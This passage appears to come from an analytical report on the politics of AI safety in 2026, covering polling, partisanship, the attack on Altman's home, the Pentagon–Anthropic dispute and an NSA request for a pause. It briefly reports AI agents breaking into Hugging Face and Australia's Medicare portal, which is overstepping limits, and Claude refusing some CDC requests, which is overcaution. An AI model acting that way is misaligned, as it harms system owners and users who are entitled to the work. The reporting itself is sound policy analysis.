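Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed. The ministry said citizens' comments had improved the plan, but it kept the draft's structure and content and didn't indicate any changes. US officials said they had listened, but didn't explain how the comments had affected their report. Australia published a summary of what it had heard and set up a temporary group of experts, as some respondents had urged.

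Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, which linked particular concerns to particular actions. Influence is also hard to prove either way, because a government can ignore a comment and still end up doing what the commenter wanted. And officials had some reason for caution, since doing what 73 people, mostly academics, asked for in Colombia wouldn't have meant following public opinion.

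The failure to explain is harder to excuse, since giving reasons would have taken very little effort. Many people already expect to be ignored. Across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, only 32% think their government would be likely to adopt opinions given in a public consultation. A testing institute that asks the public about acceptable risk and then says nothing more could end up with less trust than if it had never asked.

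### How wording changes the answers

Small changes in a poll question can reverse the result, so a company and a campaigner could quote different answers to support opposing positions. Aaronson and Moreno cite polling in which people preferred that AI companies regulate AI, although only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves.

Specific examples can also change people's answers. In Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL*, American voters leaned against using AI in war. But when the pollsters described AI processing targeting data in Iran, more voters supported it than opposed it, because they saw a difference between analysing information and making the decision. Support for "AI safety" could also shift once people hear what a project does. Someone who likes the phrase may dislike paying researchers to make a model misbehave, even though that is a normal way to test it.

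*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a survey commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative groups whose members' work is threatened by AI. The survey found that AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than American leadership over China in technology. As the sponsor, the campaign chose the questions. The finding may still be right, and Shor also found large majorities for immediate government action after reminding people about China. But almost no one opposes "guardrails" in the abstract, so asking about a six-month delay to a new model would be a harder test of public support.

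### What would show support for safety research

A better survey would describe the work in plain terms and state its cost. Researchers could adapt Lundgren and Tallberg's method and ask people to choose between ways of spending the same public money, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, retraining workers or policing online fraud. They could vary who does the testing (a company's own team, a university or a government institute) and who funds it. If people supported the testing only when no company was involved, that would help separate support for the work from dislike of AI companies.

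They should also word each question in several ways, give each version to different people, and report all the results. Attitudes that stay the same across wordings are more likely to hold up in a political argument.

Researchers would need to measure legitimacy separately. They could ask people who are looking forward to a new model whether a testing institute should have the right to hold it back. They could also tell survey respondents that a minister plans to close the institute, offer them the chance to write to their representative, and count how many do.

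## Whether public attention to AI danger causes a backlash

Strict AI laws probably need public attention, because a legislator gains little by voting for rules that nobody is asking for. But attention also alerts people who oppose those rules. It can cause the parties to take opposite sides, give AI investors a reason to pay for a hostile campaign, or lead a frightened person to think violence is justified, and there were signs of all three in 2026.

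### How issues become partisan

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones describe the usual pattern. For long periods, a small circle of officials, committees and interest groups handles a subject as a technical matter and changes policy gradually. Then a disaster, a social movement or a new moral argument brings in party leaders and the wider public, and policy can change suddenly.

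*Preventing AI Safety Politicization*, a 2025 post on the EA Forum, uses this theory to compare issues that divided the parties with issues that didn't. Its author, who writes as closetsolipsist, says they are not an expert and that they used language models to find and summarise research, so the post is more useful for its ideas than as evidence.

Gun control is its main example of an issue that divided the parties. Americans had mostly treated it as a question of preventing crime. In 1977 activists at the National Rifle Association's convention turned the organisation from hunting and marksmanship towards defending the right to bear arms. Gun control gradually became a matter of identity, and states moved in opposite directions. But most people in both parties still want to keep guns from anyone under a domestic violence restraining order. If AI safety divided the parties in the same way,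 some measures would probably keep support in both.

The parties never divided like this over the ozone layer. The evidence of damage was clear and immediate, and the industry helped work out a solution. In 1988 the US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting the chemicals responsible, by 83 votes to 0. With AI, by contrast, no single measurement of the danger convinces everyone, and the industry is split between company heads who say they want slower development and investors who pay to fight regulation.

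The post suggests giving both parties the same facts through standard tests run by organisations such as METR and a confidential database where companies report incidents, as airlines do. It also advises against letting any one group become the symbolic owner of AI safety.

Who speaks for the issue matters because most voters don't study policy, and many take their lead from politicians. In *Party over Policy* (2003), psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students a welfare policy and told them which party backed it. They mostly followed their own party, whether the policy was generous or harsh. People may also move away from a position because the other side holds it. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue in *Party Cues in the News* (2021) that Republicans' doubts about climate change grew partly in reaction to Democratic politicians in the news. If voters react the same way to AI policy,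 a bill from Bernie Sanders could put off Republicans who would otherwise have liked its contents.

### Experiments on radical flanks

Attention also attracts activists whom a movement can't control. Leicht doubts that moderate safety groups could keep enough distance from them to benefit from the contrast.

The best-known evidence of such a benefit comes from *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022). In the first of its two experiments, about 1,100 people read about an animal rights group whose goals and tactics varied at random. In some versions the group held peaceful marches, while in others it blocked traffic, poured blood on streets and delivery trucks, and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, peaceful group. The other experiment repeated this with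 about 1,650 people and two climate groups.

Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the second, peaceful group. In the climate experiment, average support for the peaceful group was 73 out of 100 among people who had read about the first group damaging property and throwing stones, and 69 among the rest. The gain was small in both experiments, about 0.14 standard deviations. In the animal rights experiment, the first group lost roughly four times as much support by using radical tactics as the peaceful group gained. Radical *goals* had no significant effect on support for the peaceful group. This suggests that a group demanding a permanent ban on superintelligence would have little effect on support for a group that only wants testing.

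A larger French experiment, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no such benefit. It showed a representative sample of 8,001 people either no protest or one of four: a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. The extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax, with larger reductions for more extreme protests. A moderate group did not benefit from them.

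Smaller studies have had conflicting results. Dasch and colleagues gave 485 people in Britain an invented news report about protesters who were nonviolent, violent or had a radical flank (Faunalytics, *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support*). *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) says that this study and a second one in the US found that radicals can help moderates while hurting themselves. Nylund and colleagues tested 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, and found that extreme protest alienated people from the activists but no evidence that it hurt the wider movement (Anthropocene Magazine, 2025). With samples this small, they could easily have missed a modest loss of support for the movement.

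A real campaign also provides some evidence. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of the moderate group Friends of the Earth. But this was not a randomized experiment, so something else could explain the link.

The French study deserves the most weight because it was large, representative and preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to a plan in advance. But none of the experiments tested anything like an attempt to kill someone. Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit could shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that radicals and moderates are one group, which opponents in the AI debate soon began trying to do.

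### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away. Authorities say he had gone there within an hour of the attack and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt.

Moreno-Gama allegedly carried kerosene and a document that discussed killing Altman, listed other AI executives and warned of humanity's "impending extinction". He faces federal charges and state charges that include attempted murder, and he pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May (Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026)). In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August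 (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026)).

He had spent time in forums about AI risk. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had no role in the group and attended none of its events. Fortune (2026) reported that in December he wrote on the server that it was "time to actually act". He also asked on the forum of Stop AI, a separate protest group, whether talking about violence would get him banned. Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* reports that, according to Stop AI, he stopped posting after someone told him it would.

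PauseAI and Stop AI both disavowed violence. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, another group that warns about AI, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

Many people outside the field were less troubled. Transformer found users on X calling the attack justified, and Instagram users, many under their full names, joking about it and asking where to donate bail money. These comments show that approval wasn't limited to people who worry about extinction, but not how common it was.

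Some industry supporters blamed safety advocates. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". Others pointed out that AI executives had given similar warnings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said some criticism of AI was not responsible and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers", though he viewed Lehane's remarks more favorably after reading them in full.

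Warnings about extinction may well have influenced this suspect, but they aren't the only source of threats. Days earlier, somebody had fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who supported a local data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton research group that tracks political violence, counted at least six cases in a year in which local officials were threatened or harassed over AI policy or data centres. If safety researchers had stayed silent, it wouldn't have done much to calm people who were angry about a data centre near their homes.

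### Whether organising prevents violence

PauseAI argues that frightened people will look for something to do, and that without peaceful movements they will act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Transformer adds that if warnings of catastrophe reliably radicalised people, one might expect decades of climate activism to have led to violence against oil executives, which hasn't happened.

The attack is weak evidence either way, partly because nobody can count the attacks that a movement prevented. If the charges are true, contact with two organisations that forbid violence didn't stop Moreno-Gama. But he posted an average of one or two messages a month, which is very different from working alongside people who might notice that something is wrong.

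Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, doesn't blame the safety community. But Covarrubias thinks people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, so preventing radicalisation requires active effort. That seems right, and some groups had already learned it. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 because of a threat reportedly made by an activist linked to Stop AI. Stop AI says it removed its co-founders that year over provocative statements about violence.

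The Center for AI Safety had also parted with John Sherman, long before the attack, over his remark about burning down laboratories, saying the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman hadn't threatened anyone, but a moderate group is more believable when it condemns an attack if it has already rejected such language.

The attack doesn't seem to have set back safety policy. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that Steve Bannon and other conservatives signed the Humans First letter in May, asking Trump for safety tests. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that by then the administration had also become more worried about frontier models, mainly because they could threaten computer security. That worry may have outweighed any damage from the attack.

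### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had joined that summer after about three years at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that could improve itself.

Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he didn't call it fake. He thought it was weak because researchers who saw the dangers kept working, believing that a competitor would go faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

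The posts had nearly 76 million views within hours and 173 million by late September, though fewer people saw them, since one person can account for several views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His reply made it harder to dismiss Coxon as one unhappy former employee.

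Politicians from both parties responded within a day. Ted Cruz, who had pushed to block state AI laws the year before, called AI a "catastrophic risk" on a television talk show and said he found Coxon's posts highly concerning (International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026)). Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce his superintelligence bill (Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026)).

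Nate Soares of MIRI used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but about six representatives came with questions to a meeting planned with just one. METR's president and the head of Apollo Research then testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue AI". An observer quoted by Mowshowitz thought senators from both parties understood the danger and wanted new laws and stricter liability for developers. The observer was plainly sympathetic, and a single hearing involves only a few senators, but safety advocates had seldom had an audience like this.

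Coxon's posts may have spread so far partly because people had already seen evidence that the companies couldn't fully control what they had built. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models.

### The campaign against safety advocates

Hostile posts about safety advocates also increased sharply. Tyler Johnston (2026) studied them in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* for Model Republic, an online publication that investigates the AI industry. With the help of AI tools, he collected over 10,000 posts by searching X for keywords. He identified dozens of accounts promoting the campaign's message and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. Each line of attack spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation.

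Many of the most active accounts belonged to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups with ties to the industry. One of these groups, Innovation Council Action, has David Sacks's approval and planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans in the midterms, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. Johnston also found prominent critics with no known industry ties, including some on the left who dismiss fears about AI as hype.

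In November Model Republic published a second investigation, Philip Dowdell's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* Dowdell found that somebody had likely paid more than 80 influencers on X to share articles favourable to the industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts weren't labelled as advertisements. He also found that some of these campaigns shared connections with Innovation Council Action.

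Neither investigation shows that Innovation Council Action directed the September attacks. Accounts with similar interests may post similar messages at the same time because they are reacting to the same news. Johnston searched for hostile messages, so his collection can't show how common they were relative to posts supporting Coxon, and he didn't measure whether they changed anyone's mind. Dowdell's evidence suggests that some influencers took money, but a connection between campaigns doesn't establish who paid for a particular post.

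Model Republic has an interest in this dispute because it belongs to The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Johnston runs and that campaigns for more oversight of AI companies. Johnston accepts that safety groups are well funded and deserve scrutiny, but he objects that the accusers who call them a paid influence campaign seem to be running one themselves.

A policy proposal, rather than public attention, may have provoked the campaign. Soon after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development and outside monitors, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the general idea. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* attacks the proposal as a plan for a cartel, a charge that depends on the companies' support. Opponents might have fought the proposal just as hard if Coxon had resigned quietly.

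Some of the attacks had begun earlier. In July Innovation Council was already mocking the turnout at Humans First's protests. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) pointed out that the group's first employees had been staff of the Center for AI Safety, and that a Green Party chapter had helped organise a protest near Chicago. Humans First had invited some of this by calling itself conservative. But Townhall treated the group's work with people from other parties as proof of deception, and the EA Forum post recommends roughly that kind of cooperation.

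The post's advice about neutral testing had a similar problem. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) calls the field "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts". Its evidence about METR includes the chief executive's views on immigration, Anthropic's preference for METR as an evaluator, and METR's work with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that gets more than half its money from the federal government. This evidence doesn't show that METR's tests were wrong, but readers who accept the charge have a reason to ignore the results without looking at them, so good measurements alone won't get both parties to accept the same facts.

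### Whether support became partisan

Donald Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a "hoax", and the White House shared a post from a Pentagon account saying America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". JD Vance asked why the largest AI companies were now begging for regulation. Johnston thinks the campaign is working, partly because the White House has joined in, whereas Mowshowitz thinks such attacks are having less and less effect. Both want stricter oversight of AI, and neither directly measures the effect.

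Not all Republican politicians followed the president. Cruz had already called the risk catastrophic, and at the hearing Josh Hawley, a very conservative senator, showed a slide about the Hugging Face break-in. Republicans had also broken with the White House in 2025 over state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a congresswoman, said she would have voted against the budget bill if she had known it contained a ban on such laws, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

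Voters were even less divided. David Shor found that large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action on AI. He polled soon after Coxon's resignation, perhaps too early to show the full effect of the campaign. But in autumn polling in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, most Republicans still agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival.

Pew found that AI mattered more to supporters of Democratic candidates than to supporters of Republican ones. This gap can turn into a real division, because it gives Democratic politicians more reason to talk about AI, and Republican voters may then come to see it as a Democratic issue.

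Public attention to AI danger in 2026 did bring a backlash, but mostly from the White House, people with ties to the industry and political commentators. By late autumn it hadn't turned Republican voters against AI safety in general, though particular policies were closer to being identified with one party. Sanders and a House Democrat sponsored the proposed ban on superintelligence, and Trump has rejected a slowdown. A Republican senator who wants mandatory testing can still point to Bannon's signature on the May letter, but would find it much harder to explain a vote for the Sanders bill.

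## How governments have redirected or penalised safety work

In 2026 the White House used social media to join the attacks on safety advocates. Governments can also act more forcefully, by rewriting a testing body's instructions, cancelling a company's contracts or asking researchers to stop. They may do so because a new government has different priorities, because the military depends on a supplier it doesn't control, because a discovery threatens national security, or because an accident makes inaction look irresponsible. In most of the recent cases, public opinion had little influence on the outcome.

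### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023) that the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The institute would look at dangers ranging from bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI, according to UKAuthority's *UK Government launches AI Safety Institute*.

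In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI.

The American institute changed more. The Biden administration had created it, also in November 2023, inside the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Its staff were to write tests and guidelines for advanced models, and guidance on problems such as algorithmic discrimination. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still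 test models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it would also look for hidden flaws in foreign AI and resist "unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. That last job is hard to combine with testing, as promoting nuclear power was with regulating it, although CAISI has no regulatory power.

A change of government explains the American case better than the British one. Labour had replaced the Conservatives seven months before Kyle's announcement, but it kept the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, who said the work had been about security from the start. After the name change, the institute built a technical staff of more than 100 and continued its work on keeping AI under control, launching the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for such research.

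In the US, the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and the administration took none of the institute's staff to that month's AI summit in Paris. The institute's agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic survived. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found a way for attackers to take over computers that the ChatGPT agent was using. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary testing run by the National Security Agency (NSA), so CAISI is no longer the only government body in this field.

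Public support played almost no part in any of this. In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits asked Congress to establish the American institute permanently in law, but it didn't. In Britain the objections came mainly from specialists such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and was alarmed that the British institute's remit no longer included bias.

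Both governments cut the work closest to everyday complaints about AI and kept the work that security officials wanted. Someone who worries mostly about catastrophes might approve, especially in Britain. But this also leaves the institutes heavily dependent on the goodwill of a few departments, and gives people who worry about unfair treatment by an algorithm less reason to defend them.

### The Pentagon's demand

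The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been a satisfied customer of Anthropic. From March 2025 it used a version of Claude built for national security work, under terms that prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In July it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

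That autumn the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without human control, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that otherwise he would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would let the department exclude it on security grounds, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how both threats could be justified, since one treats the company as a danger to the military and the other treats it as essential.

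Amodei refused in a public statement two days later. On 27 February Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Anthropic received the formal designation, made under two separate laws, on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about the contract and said "we are very close here".

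### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's best argument is about authority, since voters can remove a president who uses weapons badly but can't remove the head of Anthropic. Congress acted on a similar principle when it put atomic energy under civilian control in 1946. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. As an example, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions to their limits if the department called them when the need arose. No commander would want to depend on calling a supplier during a battle.

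Officials also feared that undisclosed guardrails reflecting Anthropic's own morality could endanger soldiers and civilians, according to Lawfare. The fear is understandable, because in 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. But Anthropic worked to fix the problem once it heard about it, and Lin found no sign that the agency thought the company had acted in bad faith.

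None of this explains why the department needed to impose such a severe penalty. It could have hired another company, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. Elected officials have more authority than a company over how the armed forces fight, but that does not give them a right to buy the company's product on any terms they like.

OpenAI's contracts make the penalty look even stranger. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If so, the department accepted limits from OpenAI that sound very similar to those it had rejected from another supplier. The exact wording, and who gets to interpret it, may explain the difference. OpenAI also says companies should help inform such decisions but not make them alone, and it supports legislation on the riskiest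 military uses. Legislation would properly answer Hegseth's objection, because Congress would set the limits.

### Two courts disagree about the motive

In March Lin temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and one of the two designations. On 27 August she ruled all three unlawful. The law behind that designation concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found that Anthropic was not one. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models, and neither side disputed that Anthropic couldn't alter or switch off a model once the department had it.

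Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. Michael had complained in his memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also thought that officials who truly feared sabotage would not have kept negotiating a contract.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. It was reviewing the other designation, made under a broader law that covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the reason (The National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

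They also rejected the claim of retaliation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree to Contract Terms* (2026) reprints their argument that the department had kept giving Anthropic work even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. The talks continued after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, they argued, and the department acted only when the talks broke down.

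The courts read "supply chain risk" differently because they were applying different laws, and the majority said it did not disagree with Lin on that point. But the courts disagree about why officials acted. The dates don't resolve that disagreement, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a public criticism and the final refusal of a contract term. The email of 4 March is harder for the government to explain. It suggests that officials would have accepted Anthropic as a supplier within days if the wording had suited them, in which case they were using a security label as a bargaining tool. That could be true whether or not they also resented the criticism.

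The appeals court's reading of "manipulate" matters more for safety work than the argument about motive. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is one of the most common safety techniques, and the department can now treat it as grounds for excluding a supplier. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that this could affect any contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. According to the National Law Review, the reasoning could even apply to a software company that sends routine updates. Companies that want defence work now have a reason to offer models with fewer restrictions.

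### What protected Anthropic

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, former military leaders, the American Civil Liberties Union, employees of OpenAI and Google, Catholic theologians, and the technology industry's main trade associations. In the spring, only one outside brief supported the government. Many of Anthropic's supporters had their own reasons to worry about free speech or government contracts, so they don't necessarily support safety research.

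The briefs didn't persuade the appeals court. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case, because it was reluctant to manage the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". A company has little reason to think that speaking out will protect it, whether it accepts Lin's account that Anthropic was punished for arguing in public or the appeals court's account that doing so made no difference.

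Lin's rulings protected Anthropic, and so did the quality of its models. In April, while the lawsuits continued, the NSA and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws. Anthropic had feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred worried corporate customers had contacted it. Yet the appeals court noted reports that the company's value had since risen above $900 billion. A small safety laboratory that lost its government contracts would not have that financial protection.

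Opponents have also used Anthropic's own warnings against it, as Somerville residents did with the biologists' warnings about DNA research. In November, a Trump-aligned think tank cited the company's statements about the dangers of advanced AI when it urged the appeals court not to reconsider (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

Anthropic had asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), Morse expects the court to agree to Anthropic's request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November,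 so Anthropic entered December barred from Defense Department work, including through contractors. Lin's ruling left other agencies free to use Claude.

### The NSA asks for a pause

The New York Times reported the next request in early December 2026, saying that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. This research could make everyone less secure if it leaked. According to Digg's summary of the story, the agency wanted a small team coordinating with it to do any further research. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

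In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced no pause and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The statement doesn't show that they refused the NSA outright, since they could have agreed to some of its terms in private.

The NSA has a reasonable case for secrecy. Replacing widely used encryption can take years, and criminals could exploit a published weakness the same day. The physicists who kept quiet about fission in 1939 had similar fears, although they chose secrecy themselves.

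But the NSA also breaks other countries' codes, so it may want some weaknesses to stay unfixed. Outsiders can't tell which of its two jobs prompted the request. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for disclosing discoveries carefully but not slowing the research. Her reason was that nobody can assume a discovery will stay in one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause would mostly delay the people trying to repair the damage.

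The public couldn't have protected this research, because hardly anyone outside the companies and the government knew about the request until a newspaper reported it. The companies had some leverage because the NSA needed their cooperation. A university group that relied on federal grants would have found it harder to refuse.

### An agent in Australia's Medicare portal

Australia's government came under pressure to intervene because of an accident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tougher rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

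Less than a year earlier, in its December 2025 National AI Plan, the same government had set aside a proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and chosen to rely mostly on existing laws. One breach of a health system seems to have influenced ministers more than all the submissions to the government's 2023 consultation. Public opinion may still have mattered indirectly, since few ministers would want to defend a company whose software had broken into Medicare.

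The government's complaint about the delay is hard to rebut, because for about three months officials couldn't check the portal for other damage or decide whether to warn patients. Australia already requires many organisations to report serious breaches of personal data that they hold. That rule applies less clearly to a company whose agent breaks into somebody else's system, so a short deadline for reporting such incidents would be a sensible reform. It would also help safety teams inside AI companies, who could point to the law if a manager wanted to keep an incident quiet.

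Broader rules carry more risk for safety work. Testers need to let agents attempt break-ins under controlled conditions to find out what the agents can do, and a law written in anger over accidents could make those tests illegal too.

### The danger of too little intervention

Governments could also lose the ability to intervene when they need to. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) examines how this might happen. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants a halt, but most of the argument also applies to milder measures, because even a government that only wanted to slow development or require certain safety techniques would have to know who is training what.

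Barnett argues that the easiest time to stop a catastrophically dangerous model is before anyone trains it. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but a few chips can run it afterwards. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that a company or country has deleted every copy.

That chance shrinks as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose training a model takes 100,000 chips today. After two years, developers could train an equally capable one in the same time with about 11,000 chips at the slow rate, or fewer than 30 at the fast one. Inspectors could probably find a cluster of 11,000 chips, but 30 might fit in an ordinary office.

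Politics could also end the opportunity to restrict AI. As people come to rely on AI at work and at home, they may side with AI companies against restrictions that threaten it, rather than support safety as campaigners usually hope. The companies will also have more money to lobby with. Barnett thinks their influence could be reversed but that dependence on AI would be hard to undo. In an early example of such dependence, the Pentagon threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude.

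Barnett proposes that governments track advanced chips, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places, and require developers to report dangerous capabilities and incidents. Inspectors could work permanently inside AI companies, as they do at American nuclear plants. These steps would cost much less than a halt, and Barnett wants them soon because nobody can say in advance where the point of no return is. This argument for acting soon is persuasive for chip tracking, which would be useful under almost any policy. It is weaker for restrictions on research, which Barnett thinks a long halt would need and which could also stop safety researchers.

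The Anthropic dispute showed how quickly Washington can punish a supplier, but it gave officials no new way to count chips or inspect a training run. It may also have made companies more cautious about what they tell the government. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the penalties would discourage open debate about the risks of their technology. Officials learned of the weaknesses in encryption because OpenAI and Anthropic told them. If companies decide that such openness is dangerous, governments will need compulsory reporting to know as much as they do now.

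## How AI developers take part in politics, and the charge of capture

Officials learn much of what they know about AI's dangers from the companies that build it, and those companies also lobby them on policy. Developers endorse public statements, publish accounts of their own failures, draft bills and fund election campaigns. Critics often call all of this regulatory capture, even when a company is asking for more regulation, but the charge fits some of these activities much better than others.

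### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

About 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI research that AI systems do themselves. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together.

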